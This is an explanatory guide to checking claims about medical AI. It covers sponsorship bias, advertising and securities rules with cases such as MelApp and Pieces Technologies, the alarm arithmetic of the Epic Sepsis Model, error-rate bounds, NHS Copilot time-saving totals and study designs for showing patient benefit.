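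The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Careless methods therefore don't seem to explain why sponsored studies favour their sponsors. A well-run study can still do so if the company picks a weak comparator, chooses patients likely to do well, or leaves a disappointing study unpublished. The review also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, which is another reason to read the results tables first.

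A more innocent explanation may be that companies pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. Comparing trials of the same treatment that had different funders reduces this problem. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the effect. But in trials with a high risk of funder influence, effects were 12% larger on average. If a treatment multiplied the odds of death by 0.80 in other trials, the figure in these trials would typically be about 0.70.

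The researchers call for confirmation of that result, and a larger project has begun to provide some. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary estimate that commercially funded trials show effects about 10% larger than other trials. Together, the two analyses suggest that the bias is real but often modest. A 10% exaggeration wouldn't make a useless product appear to cut deaths by 20%, but unpublished trials could make the true gap larger than either estimate.

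There is less evidence for AI. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared studies of AI that looks for broken bones on X-rays. In industry-funded studies, the AI working alone had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. In the other studies, its sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with fractures, an AI with the industry-funded figures would find 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms. With the other figures, it would find 178 fractures and raise 80 false alarms.

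The industry-funded studies looked better on one measure and worse on the other. A lower threshold for raising an alarm or differences between the patients could produce that pattern without any bias. Only four of the industry-funded studies reported results for AI alone, and Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether the gap was larger than chance would produce. A company could still advertise the 94% and leave out the false alarms, which is a good reason to ask for both numbers.

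*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease, 22 of which reported a significant benefit on their main measure. The reviewers recorded who funded the trials but ran no subgroup analyses, because too few trials measured the same outcomes. The review therefore does not show whether company funding made a favourable result more likely.

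Developers can also raise a product's score without meaning to. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of AI for fungal infections of the skin, hair and nails, notes that people who built a tool know how to prepare the samples and read the output. A study they run measures the tool at its best, without the mistakes that ordinary staff will make.

### The case for company research

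Ignoring every study that a maker pays for would be a mistake, because often only the maker has the software, the records of how it behaved and the money to test it. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, a paper about insomnia programmes, points out that in some fields private money may be the only funding available. If companies stopped paying for trials, there would probably be fewer trials. Drug Discovery News reports that two specialists made a similar argument about drug research. They recommended that, instead of excluding sponsors, regulators require companies to publish all results.

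Some safeguards make a company's study much easier to trust. The researchers can register their plan before they start, so outsiders can see whether they later changed the main outcome. A university team can hold the data and do the analysis, and the contract can give that team the right to publish whatever it finds. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, tells researchers to describe exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A checker can usually find this in a paper's funding statement. A statement that the funders had no role in study design is more reassuring than one that says only that the manufacturer funded the study.

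Registering a trial helps only if people check whether its results were published. According to Informa Connect's *Study raises transparency concerns about clinical trials involving AI*, researchers had published results for 101 of 1,106 completed AI studies on a trial registry. Some of the others may have appeared in journals without a link to the registry. When a company cites one favourable trial, it's worth searching the registry for other completed trials of the same product that have no published results.

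Independent studies are better still where they exist. For commercial AI that reads eye images, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 50 of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer.

### Everyone else has interests too

A hospital that has bought the sepsis alert may want it to look successful. The executive who approved the purchase would have to explain a failure, and some hospitals own shares in products they helped to develop. But the hospital also has the records that could show whether the alert works, so its figures can be the best available. A checker should ask who did the analysis and whether the hospital would have published a bad result.

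Companies that sell help with AI projects, such as IBM and Deloitte, can win clients with both optimistic and gloomy numbers. Estiri's commentary cites an IBM survey in which chief executives said that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the returns they expected, and a Deloitte report in which 91% of organisations planned to spend more on AI. A company that reads these figures may hire a consultant to avoid a disappointing project or to keep up with other companies. Like the 42% in the same commentary, the 25% covers companies in general, not just healthcare.

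A company's rivals have a motive to find fault with its health claims, and often the expertise to do it well. US law lets a company sue if a competitor's false advertising harms its business. If a rival publishes a comparison of two sepsis alerts, a checker should look at whether the rival used the current version of both and set their alarm thresholds fairly.

Critics may gain attention, research money or support for a policy they prefer. At the same conference as Morley, Joe Zhang compared some AI used in health research to "snake oil". He said that developers sometimes test a tool only on the data they used to build it, and evaluate it themselves. Zhang is head of data science at the London AI Centre, and according to Digital Health News he wants the NHS to solve more of its own problems in partnership with technology companies, which could mean more work for centres like his. It is easy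 to check whether a particular product was tested in the way he describes, but harder to check the "snake oil" comparison, and the article includes no examples or figures to support it.

None of these interests makes a claim false. If a rival's paper includes its data and the calculation is right, the motive for writing it doesn't matter much.

### What US advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive advertising. Under that law, a company must have adequate evidence for an advertising claim before making it, a duty known as substantiation. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which broadly means studies that qualified people have carried out and assessed objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept as reliable. In its 2022 guidance on health products, the FTC says that health benefit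 claims will generally need randomised controlled trials in people.

The duty covers implied claims as well as explicit ones. If an ordinary reader would take "our sepsis alert cut deaths by 20%" to mean that the alert saved lives, the company needs evidence that it did, and a before-and-after comparison with no control group would probably fall short. A company that adds "clinically proven" needs clinical proof. Finding a supportive study a year later doesn't make the original advertisement lawful, so it is useful to ask a company what evidence it held on the day it first published the claim.

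The FTC applied the standard to health software in two cases from 2015. Users of the phone apps MelApp and Mole Detective photographed a mole, and the app rated the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. A wrong "low" rating could persuade someone with melanoma not to see a doctor. In its complaint, the FTC said that MelApp's seller, Health Discovery Corporation, had deceptively claimed that the app could assess the risk accurately, even at an early stage, and that science had proved its accuracy.

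Under the settlement, Health Discovery can't claim that any device detects melanoma or improves the chance of finding it early unless it has evidence from human clinical testing of that device. The company also had to give up $17,963, according to the FTC. MelApp cost $1.99, and MDedge, a medical news site, reports that its US sales came to just over $17,000 in about two and a half years. The company therefore paid little or nothing beyond what the app had brought in.

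The FTC's commissioners voted 4–1 to file a complaint against the sellers of Mole Detective, with Maureen Ohlhausen against. In a statement on the FTC's website, she accepted that the companies had no evidence that their apps were more accurate than users checking their own moles, and said she would have supported a complaint limited to that claim. The comparison matters because an app could be more accurate than users' own checks and still be far less accurate than a dermatologist. The last defendant settled in August 2015, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Resolves Case Against “Melanoma Detective” App Marketer* (2015).

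A company may also withdraw its claims before the FTC files a complaint. HeHealth sold an AI app that it said could detect sexually transmitted infections. After FTC staff questioned its evidence in 2024, the company agreed to shut down the app, remove the advertising claims and refund customers with unfulfilled purchases, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

The FTC has more recently settled one case about health and another about AI, but neither was about both. In July 2025 it announced a $150,000 settlement with NextMed, a telemedicine company that it accused of making deceptive claims about weight loss and using fake reviews (Pennic, 2025, *FTC Penalizes NextMed $150k for Deceptive Weight-Loss Claims*). In March 2026 it settled with Air AI over what it called deceptive claims about business growth and earnings.

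*What Is Operation AI Comply?*, a guide on the trade site Everything-PR last updated in October 2026, lists five companies that have settled with the FTC over AI claims since September 2024. None of them sells a medical product. The list may be incomplete, and an inquiry like the one into HeHealth can end without a formal case. Still, there are few recent federal cases to deter a company from exaggerating what its medical AI does for patients. State attorneys general can also act, as Texas's did in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims.

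### Statements to investors

A health claim can also mislead people who buy shares. US securities law prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of a security, as well as half-truths that leave out something important. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. If a small company has only one product, whether that product works is nearly always material. The law applies to private companies too.

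The legal consequences of a health claim can depend on who hears it. Investors and patients had both heard that the blood-testing technology of Theranos, a private company whose product was not AI, worked. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges about defrauding patients.

Predictions get more legal protection. A listed company that labels a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings has a "safe harbour" from many private lawsuits if the forecast turns out wrong. The safe harbour doesn't cover a company's first public offering, so it wouldn't apply to predictions in material such as the video for Anthropic's share offering. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vaguely optimistic statements, such as "We will transform sepsis care", because they are hard to prove false.

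For someone checking a health claim, the useful part of this law is the documents it requires. Companies that sell shares to the public must file descriptions of the risks to their business, and lawyers have good reason to make those descriptions candid. If a company advertises that an alert saves lives but warns in its annual report that the alert's clinical benefit remains unproven, the warning is the better guide to what the company knows.

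### Limits on promoting a medical device

The FDA clears a device for a stated use, which its public database usually gives in a short passage headed "indications for use". Doctors may generally use the device in other ways if they think it will help a patient, but the company can't freely promote those uses. If the FDA had cleared the sepsis alert to flag patients for a nurse to review, advertising it as a replacement for the nurse's judgement could require a new clearance.

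A checker can quickly compare the advertisement with the indications for use to see whether they describe the same patients and task. A mismatch is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove that the company has broken the law, because a general indication can cover some specific uses.

FDA rules also forbid a company to suggest that 510(k) clearance is official approval of its device. The company can call the device "FDA-cleared" but not "FDA-approved", because approval is a separate and more demanding process for high-risk devices. Moezzi and Hofmann found that Overjet repeatedly mentioned its FDA clearance as a mark of credibility. Companies can do that if the clearance is real, but readers may take it as evidence that the product improves health, when it mainly shows that the product is equivalent to an earlier one.

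Congress exempted some kinds of medical software from FDA clearance in 2016, and Obermeyer calls the boundary arbitrary. He says AI that reads the waveform of an electrocardiogram counts as a device, while AI that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. A product may therefore be missing from the FDA's database for a good reason, but the company should be able to explain which exemption applies.

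### The rules in Britain

In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies an advertising code that the industry writes. As in the US, advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. For medical and health claims, the evidence should include trials on people where relevant. Anyone can complain to the ASA for free. The ASA publishes its rulings, so a checker can search them for a company's name.

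The ASA can't impose fines. It tells advertisers to withdraw or change an advertisement, publicises those who refuse, and can refer them to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. The code doesn't apply to health claims in marketing aimed only at doctors, dentists and similar professionals, so it might not cover advertisements for a sepsis alert sold to hospitals or X-ray software sold to dentists. General law against misleading business advertising would still apply.

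### What these rules leave untouched

Much of what the public hears about medical AI isn't advertising. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised AI's second opinions, he was a public official arguing for a policy, so no advertising regulator would ask him for a clinical trial to support the claim. Regulators usually wouldn't ask journalists, academics or patients with nothing to sell for one either.

A company can also obey the law and still leave readers with the wrong idea. Overjet may have excellent data behind its claim of "25% higher care acceptance". If so, the claim is lawful, but patients can't tell from it whether their teeth will be healthier.

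These rules also don't require companies to show their evidence to everyone who asks. A regulator can demand the study behind an advertisement, but readers, reporters and patients generally can't. The fictional company could lawfully base its claim on a sound randomised trial and refuse to release it, which would leave the public with no source to check.

Enforcement is also slow. MelApp went on sale in 2011, and the FTC announced its settlement in 2015. A regulator may have said nothing about a current product because the evidence is good, because nobody has complained, or because an investigation is under way. A company that replies to a request for data with "no regulator has ever objected" has therefore not answered the request.

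## Checking the arithmetic behind a claim

Even when a company keeps its study private, readers can test the numbers it has published with little more than multiplication and division. The results show what a figure would mean in a hospital if it were correct, and sometimes show that two published figures are inconsistent.

### From accuracy to alarms

To turn a sensitivity and a specificity into a number of alarms, a checker also needs to know how common the condition is.

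The Epic Sepsis Model is a real product much like the fictional alert. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, meaning a test on patients from places or periods that the developer didn't use to build the model. It covered about 38,500 hospital stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For every 1,000 stays, that means:

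1. 70 patients have sepsis (7% of 1,000) and 930 don't.
2. The model flags 23 of the 70 (33%) and misses 47.
3. It also flags 158 of the 930 (17%), all of them false alarms.
4. Of the 181 alarms, 23 are right. That is 13%, or about one in eight.

The researchers reported a positive predictive value of 12%. The small difference comes from rounding the sepsis rate, and the unrounded rate of 6.6% gives 12%. If a paper's figures fail this test by a wide margin, they may describe different groups of patients, or one of them may be wrong.

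The study also found that 95% of patients without an alarm had no sepsis. That is only two percentage points better than a program that never raised an alarm, which would have scored 93% because 93% of all the patients had no sepsis.

Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and didn't count flags raised after a clinician had stepped in as successes. A later study used only data from before patients received any tests or treatment,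 and the model did no better than chance on those data, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It said the Michigan threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it can't help the model catch more patients, and the model already missed two-thirds of those with sepsis at the Michigan threshold.

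The 2021 figures describe version 1. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also adopted the international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems. The AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, at least as good overall as the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. Version 2 performed better than version 1 in all four systems. The researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which made the comparison between systems fair.

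| Health system | AUROC | Stays with sepsis | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

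The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Version 2 can't give a reliable score in the first hour without that count. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable early warning for about 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis (60% of the remaining 70%).

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. At one threshold, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other patients. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, so 1,000 visits would produce 24 correct alarms and 187 false ones. Only 11% of alarms would be correct, about the same as in 2021, but the model would miss 5 of 29 patients with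 sepsis, compared with 47 of 70 then. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

Anyone quoting a result for the Epic model should therefore say which version it describes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. In TechTarget's article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the review largely covered its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system test of version 2. That is a fair reply, but by Epic's count more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2.

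Critics can be out of date too. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues repeated the 2021 results without mentioning version 2. They also wrote that the model was in "more than half of U.S. hospitals". Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2 and gave no count for version 1. "More than half" may be a figure for Epic's record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan.

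### Very low error rates

Pieces Technologies sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the AI produces. The company's advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. His press release, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, first says the investigation found that Pieces "made deceptive claims", then says more cautiously that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals".

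Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company paid no penalty but agreed to disclose more about how it measures performance and how its products could cause harm. The settlement didn't establish the true error rate.

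A reader can still work out how much checking such a low rate would need. Suppose a share *p* of all summaries contain a severe error. The chance that one summary is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next step is to find the error rate at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore:

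*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the **rule of three**. If the true rate were higher than that limit, the chance of finding no errors would be less than about 5%.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Upper 95% limit for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
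| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Even if every check found no errors, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checks to support its claim. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A thousand checks with no errors would be a respectable test, but the true error rate could still be 300 times the advertised one.

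The difference matters because the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. About 54 of them would contain a severe error at a rate of 1 per 100,000, compared with 16,200 at a rate of 0.3%.

One severe error in the sample raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 470,000 checks. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the 3/*n* limit doubles to 6/*n*. A company could use software to check hundreds of thousands of summaries, but it would have to show how many errors the software misses. Millions of summaries without a complaint don't count as millions of checks, because a busy doctor may never compare the summary with the full record.

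A reader also needs to know what the rate counts and what "severe" means. If each summary contains 20 statements and 1 statement in 100,000 is severely wrong, up to 1 summary in 5,000 has a severe error. HIPAA Journal shortened the claim to an "error rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which would include minor mistakes that the advertised figure may have left out.

### Relative and absolute change

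The fall in the fictional company's death rate, from 15% to 12%, can be worded in several ways, some relative and some absolute.

| Wording | Working |
|---|---|
| "Deaths down by a fifth" | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| "Survival up by 3.5%" | Survival rose from 85% to 88%, and 3 ÷ 85 = 3.5% |
| "One fewer death for every 33 patients with sepsis" | 100 ÷ 3 = 33 |
| "1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions" | If 50 of every 1,000 patients admitted have sepsis, 3% of 50 = 1.5 |

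All four are correct. A company will probably choose the first and a critic the last. To compare them, a reader needs to know the two original rates and which patients they describe.

Wording also matters when the evidence is good. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Some were treated with the help of an automatic sepsis warning that also notified a pharmacist. The trial appears to be the MetroHealth study of Epic's warning system that Siwicki covers in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

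The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, a drop of 42 minutes, or 23%. Over 28 days, the median time that patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 days in the comparison group to 24.1 in the warning group, a gain of 1.6 days, or 7%. The time lost to hospital or death therefore fell from 5.5 days to 3.9, so a company could advertise "29% fewer days lost" (1.6 ÷ 5.5). The 1.6 days is the easiest figure for a patient to understand.

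Epic and the Michigan researchers seem to have described the same 2021 result in different ways. The researchers wrote that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study included 2,552 patients with sepsis, and 183 is 7.2% of them, so the two sides were almost certainly describing the same patients.

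"Only 7%" makes the benefit sound negligible, but "183 patients" doesn't account for the work needed to find them. The model raised alarms in 18% of about 38,500 stays, or roughly 6,900, so staff would have had to respond to alarms in about 38 stays for each of the 183 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each response takes and how much earlier treatment helps.

### Scaled-up totals

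Claims that AI saves millions of hours or thousands of lives often come from multiplying a small saving per person by a large number of people. The total can look precise even if one of the numbers behind it is a guess.

In October 2025 the UK government announced the results of a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. More than 30,000 National Health Service (NHS) staff took part. The press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, says the assistant could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day, and that a full rollout could save "up to 400,000 hours" a month. It also gives separate figures for some of these savings, along with the number of meetings and emails involved, so a reader can work out the time saved per meeting or email.

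| Saving | Hours a month | Monthly volume | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking notes in online meetings | 83,333 | 1 million meetings | 5 minutes per meeting |
| Summarising email chains | 271,000 | 10.3 million emails | 95 seconds per email |
| No task named | 13,200 | None given | Unknown |
| Total | 367,533 | | |

The parts add up to about 32,000 hours less than 400,000, a gap that the  words "up to" may explain. The meetings figure seems to come from multiplying a million meetings by an assumed five minutes each. It holds only if someone would otherwise take notes in every meeting and the AI's notes need little correction.

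Email accounts for most of the total, so the time saved per email is the best assumption to vary. According to the release, the saving comes from summarising "complex and long email chains", but the total requires an average saving of 95 seconds across all 10.3 million emails, and many emails are short. If summarising saved 95 seconds on one email in four and nothing on the rest, the email saving would fall to 67,750 hours and the total to about 164,000, less than half the headline figure.

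Saving 43 minutes a day over 260 weekdays adds up to 186 hours, which matches the press release's "5 weeks" per person per year if a working week is 37.5 hours. But 260 weekdays is a full year with no holidays. At that rate, each person would save about 15.5 hours a month, and 26,000 people would save 400,000 hours a month. That is fewer people than took part in the trial, so the 400,000 hours can't be the 43 minutes scaled up to a full rollout. The 100,000 users on whom the release bases its cost savings would save 1.55 million hours a month. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) nevertheless describes the 400,000 hours as equivalent to five weeks per person.

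In June 2026 the NHS in England announced that it would give Copilot to 505,000 staff. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* said the same trial showed that a full rollout could save "millions of hours" a month. Multiplying 505,000 people by 15.5 hours a month each gives 7.8 million hours. If the true average saving were 10 minutes a day instead of 43, the total would be 1.8 million hours.

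A lower figure is worth trying because the savings were participants' own estimates, as Digital Health notes, and the UK government's press release doesn't explain how the 43 minutes was calculated. People may also forget to subtract time spent correcting the AI's work. Even a correct total would be a process measure. Ministers hope staff will use the time to treat patients sooner, but a few spare minutes between tasks may not be enough for another appointment.

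A total for lives saved works the same way. Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis in the US each year. If the fictional company multiplied that by its 3 percentage points, it could announce that its alert would save 51,000 lives a year. This would assume that:

- every US hospital buys the alert;
- no hospital already has one that works as well;
- the alert has the same effect everywhere as in the company's figures;
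- the alert caused the whole fall in the death rate.

If 2 of the 3 points had some other cause, the total would drop to 17,000. If half of all patients were also in hospitals that already had an equally good alert, it would drop further, to 8,500.

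## Judging whether a study can show that patients did better

Even if a company's figures are correct, something other than its product may have caused the improvement. A study supports the company's claim only if its design can rule out the other explanations.

### Other reasons for a falling death rate

The death rate may already have been falling before the alert came into use. Suppose that at the fictional company's hospitals, 18% of patients recorded as having sepsis died in 2021, 16.5% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If the alert came into use at the start of 2024 and the rate reached 12% in 2025, the rate fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year after 2023, just as it had before.

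Hospitals also rarely change one thing at a time. In October 2015, CMS began requiring US hospitals to report how often they completed a set of treatment steps for severe sepsis. A hospital that bought a sepsis alert around then had another reason to treat patients faster. Most hospitals that install an alert also train their staff, and some set up a response team.

Hospitals often buy AI tools in response to a bad year. If a hospital's death rate normally varies between 11% and 15%, the year after a 15% year will probably be better, whatever the hospital buys. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

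Staff may use a product more readily for some patients than for others. If doctors respond quickly to alerts about patients they expect to save and slowly to alerts about patients already dying of cancer, the patients who got a quick response will do better even if the alert is useless.

Finally, the product can change which patients are counted. In the earlier example, the 250 mild cases that the alert added all survived, but the death rate can fall just as far when some of the added patients die. This would happen if the alert added 400 patients, 18 of them died, and the patients staff would have recorded anyway fared the same as before.

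| | Recorded patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| After: patients staff would have recorded anyway | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| After: milder cases the alert added | 400 | 18 | 4.5% |
| After: everyone recorded | 1,400 | 168 | 12% |

The death rate has again fallen by 20%, even though the alert saved no lives. The hospital had patients like the 400 before the alert too, and 18 of them also died, but nobody recorded them as having sepsis.

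A jump in the number of patients recorded as having sepsis is the warning sign. The safest check is to count deaths among all admitted patients, because an alert can't change who was admitted. But this makes a real benefit harder to see. If the hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 400 die, saving 30 patients with sepsis would reduce deaths to 370, and the total can easily vary by that much from year to year by chance.

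More recorded cases can also accompany a real improvement. The Michigan Hospital Medicine Safety Consortium's *Implementing Quality Improvement* summarises a hospital programme with round-the-clock sepsis screening. Afterwards, staff recorded more cases of sepsis but fewer of severe sepsis and septic shock, and deaths from all causes fell. Earlier treatment may have stopped mild cases from becoming severe, but the death rate alone couldn't show that.

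### From before-and-after studies to randomised trials

A hospital can run a before-and-after study cheaply from records it already has. The study compares the hospital with itself, so differences between hospitals don't matter, but it can't rule out any of the explanations above. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition* searched for US studies published between January 2018 and August 2023. It found 36 simple before-and-after studies and left them out of its synthesis because of their high risk of bias.

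One study in the review had two control groups. An emergency department added a "navigator" programme to its sepsis alert, and patients got antibiotics 2.8 hours sooner than patients treated before there was any alert, but no sooner than patients treated in the same period with an alert and no navigator. A researcher who compared only before and after would have attributed the 2.8 hours to the navigator, when the alert or some other change was responsible. Between 8.6% and 9.7% of patients died within 30 days in all three groups.

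An **interrupted time series** uses many measurements before and after the change, often monthly, so researchers can see whether the rate was already falling. A common version fits this equation:

death rate in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × alert + *d* × months since the alert began

Here "alert" is 0 before the alert began and 1 afterwards. The starting level is *a*, the existing monthly trend is *b*, any sudden drop is *c*, and any change in the trend is *d*. If the company's 3 points only continued an existing decline, *b* would account for them, and *c* and *d* would be close to zero. The design needs years of consistent data, and it can't separate the alert's effect from that of a training course that began in the same month. In one time series that AHRQ reviewed, deaths changed by an estimated −3.14% a month after hospitals introduced an early warning score. The 95% confidence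 interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −8.76% to +2.48%, so deaths may not have fallen.

Comparison hospitals help researchers separate the effect of an alert from changes that affect all hospitals. In a **difference-in-differences** study, researchers subtract the change at hospitals without the alert from the change at hospitals with it. In the earlier example, deaths fell by 3 points with the alert and by 2 at a similar hospital without it, so the estimated effect is a 1-point reduction. This assumes that deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had the alert. In a study of this kind, also in AHRQ's review, Schootman and colleagues estimated that a hospital's sepsis model reduced deaths by 1%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

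Researchers can also **match** patients, pairing each one who got the product with a similar one who didn't. This takes more data and statistical skill, and it can only balance the groups on factors that somebody recorded. For example, a nurse might feel that a patient looks worse than their measurements but never write it down.

In a **stepped-wedge trial**, every ward or hospital eventually gets the product, in random order. Managers who want the alert everywhere may accept this more easily than a trial that denies it to half their wards. But most of the data with the alert come from later months, so researchers must adjust for changes over time. Otherwise a general fall in deaths would make the alert look better than it is.

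A **cluster randomised trial** gives the product to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and withholds it from others during the same months. This design suits products that change how a whole team works. An **individually randomised trial** assigns each patient separately, which balances the groups best. However, nurses who receive alerts about some patients may become more watchful with all of them, which would hide part of the benefit.

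The main cost of a randomised trial is its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an individually randomised trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

For 15% and 12%, that is about 2,030 patients per group. A cluster trial needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other. Researchers multiply *n* by [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC], where *m* is the number of patients per ward and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures the resemblance. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, and each group needs about 6,050 patients.

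Even in a randomised trial, a sepsis alert can add mild cases to the group that uses it if researchers compare only patients recorded as having sepsis. They need to include everyone they randomised, or run the alert silently in the control group so that it picks out the same kinds of patients in both groups.

A weaker design is often good enough for a modest claim. A hospital deciding whether to keep a cheap AI note-taker could reasonably compare the minutes doctors spent on notes before and after adopting it. Before-and-after figures can also be convincing when an effect is sudden and very large. If the wait for antibiotics had been about three hours for years and dropped to 30 minutes in the week the alert began, few people would ask for a trial to show that something had changed that week. A 3-point fall in deaths could much more easily have another cause, so the fictional company would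 need a control group, preferably a randomised one.

### HCA's 8,000 lives

The hospital chain HCA built its own sepsis alert, SPOT (Sepsis Prediction and Optimization of Therapy). In a press release, HCA Healthcare (2019) said that SPOT, used with evidence-based treatment, "has helped save an estimated 8,000 lives in the last five years". The company gave no study or method for the figure. HCA introduced SPOT in 2018, so the alert wasn't in use for most of those five years.

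In Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet SPOT*, Jonathan Perlin, then HCA's chief medical officer, credited the 8,000 lives to both HCA's work in the Surviving Sepsis Campaign from 2013 to 2017 and the introduction of SPOT in 2018. In a 2018 article, *SPOT*, HCA Healthcare credited an earlier total of more than 5,500 lives saved over three years to its wider sepsis programme as well as the software. But the Nashville radio station WPLN reported that total as lives saved "because of artificial intelligence".

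Other details have varied too. In its 2018 article, HCA said SPOT identified sepsis about 18 hours earlier than "the best clinicians". In a later magazine piece, it said SPOT was about six hours earlier than traditional screening. It also described SPOT as using "rules-based algorithms", though in the 2019 release it had mentioned artificial intelligence.

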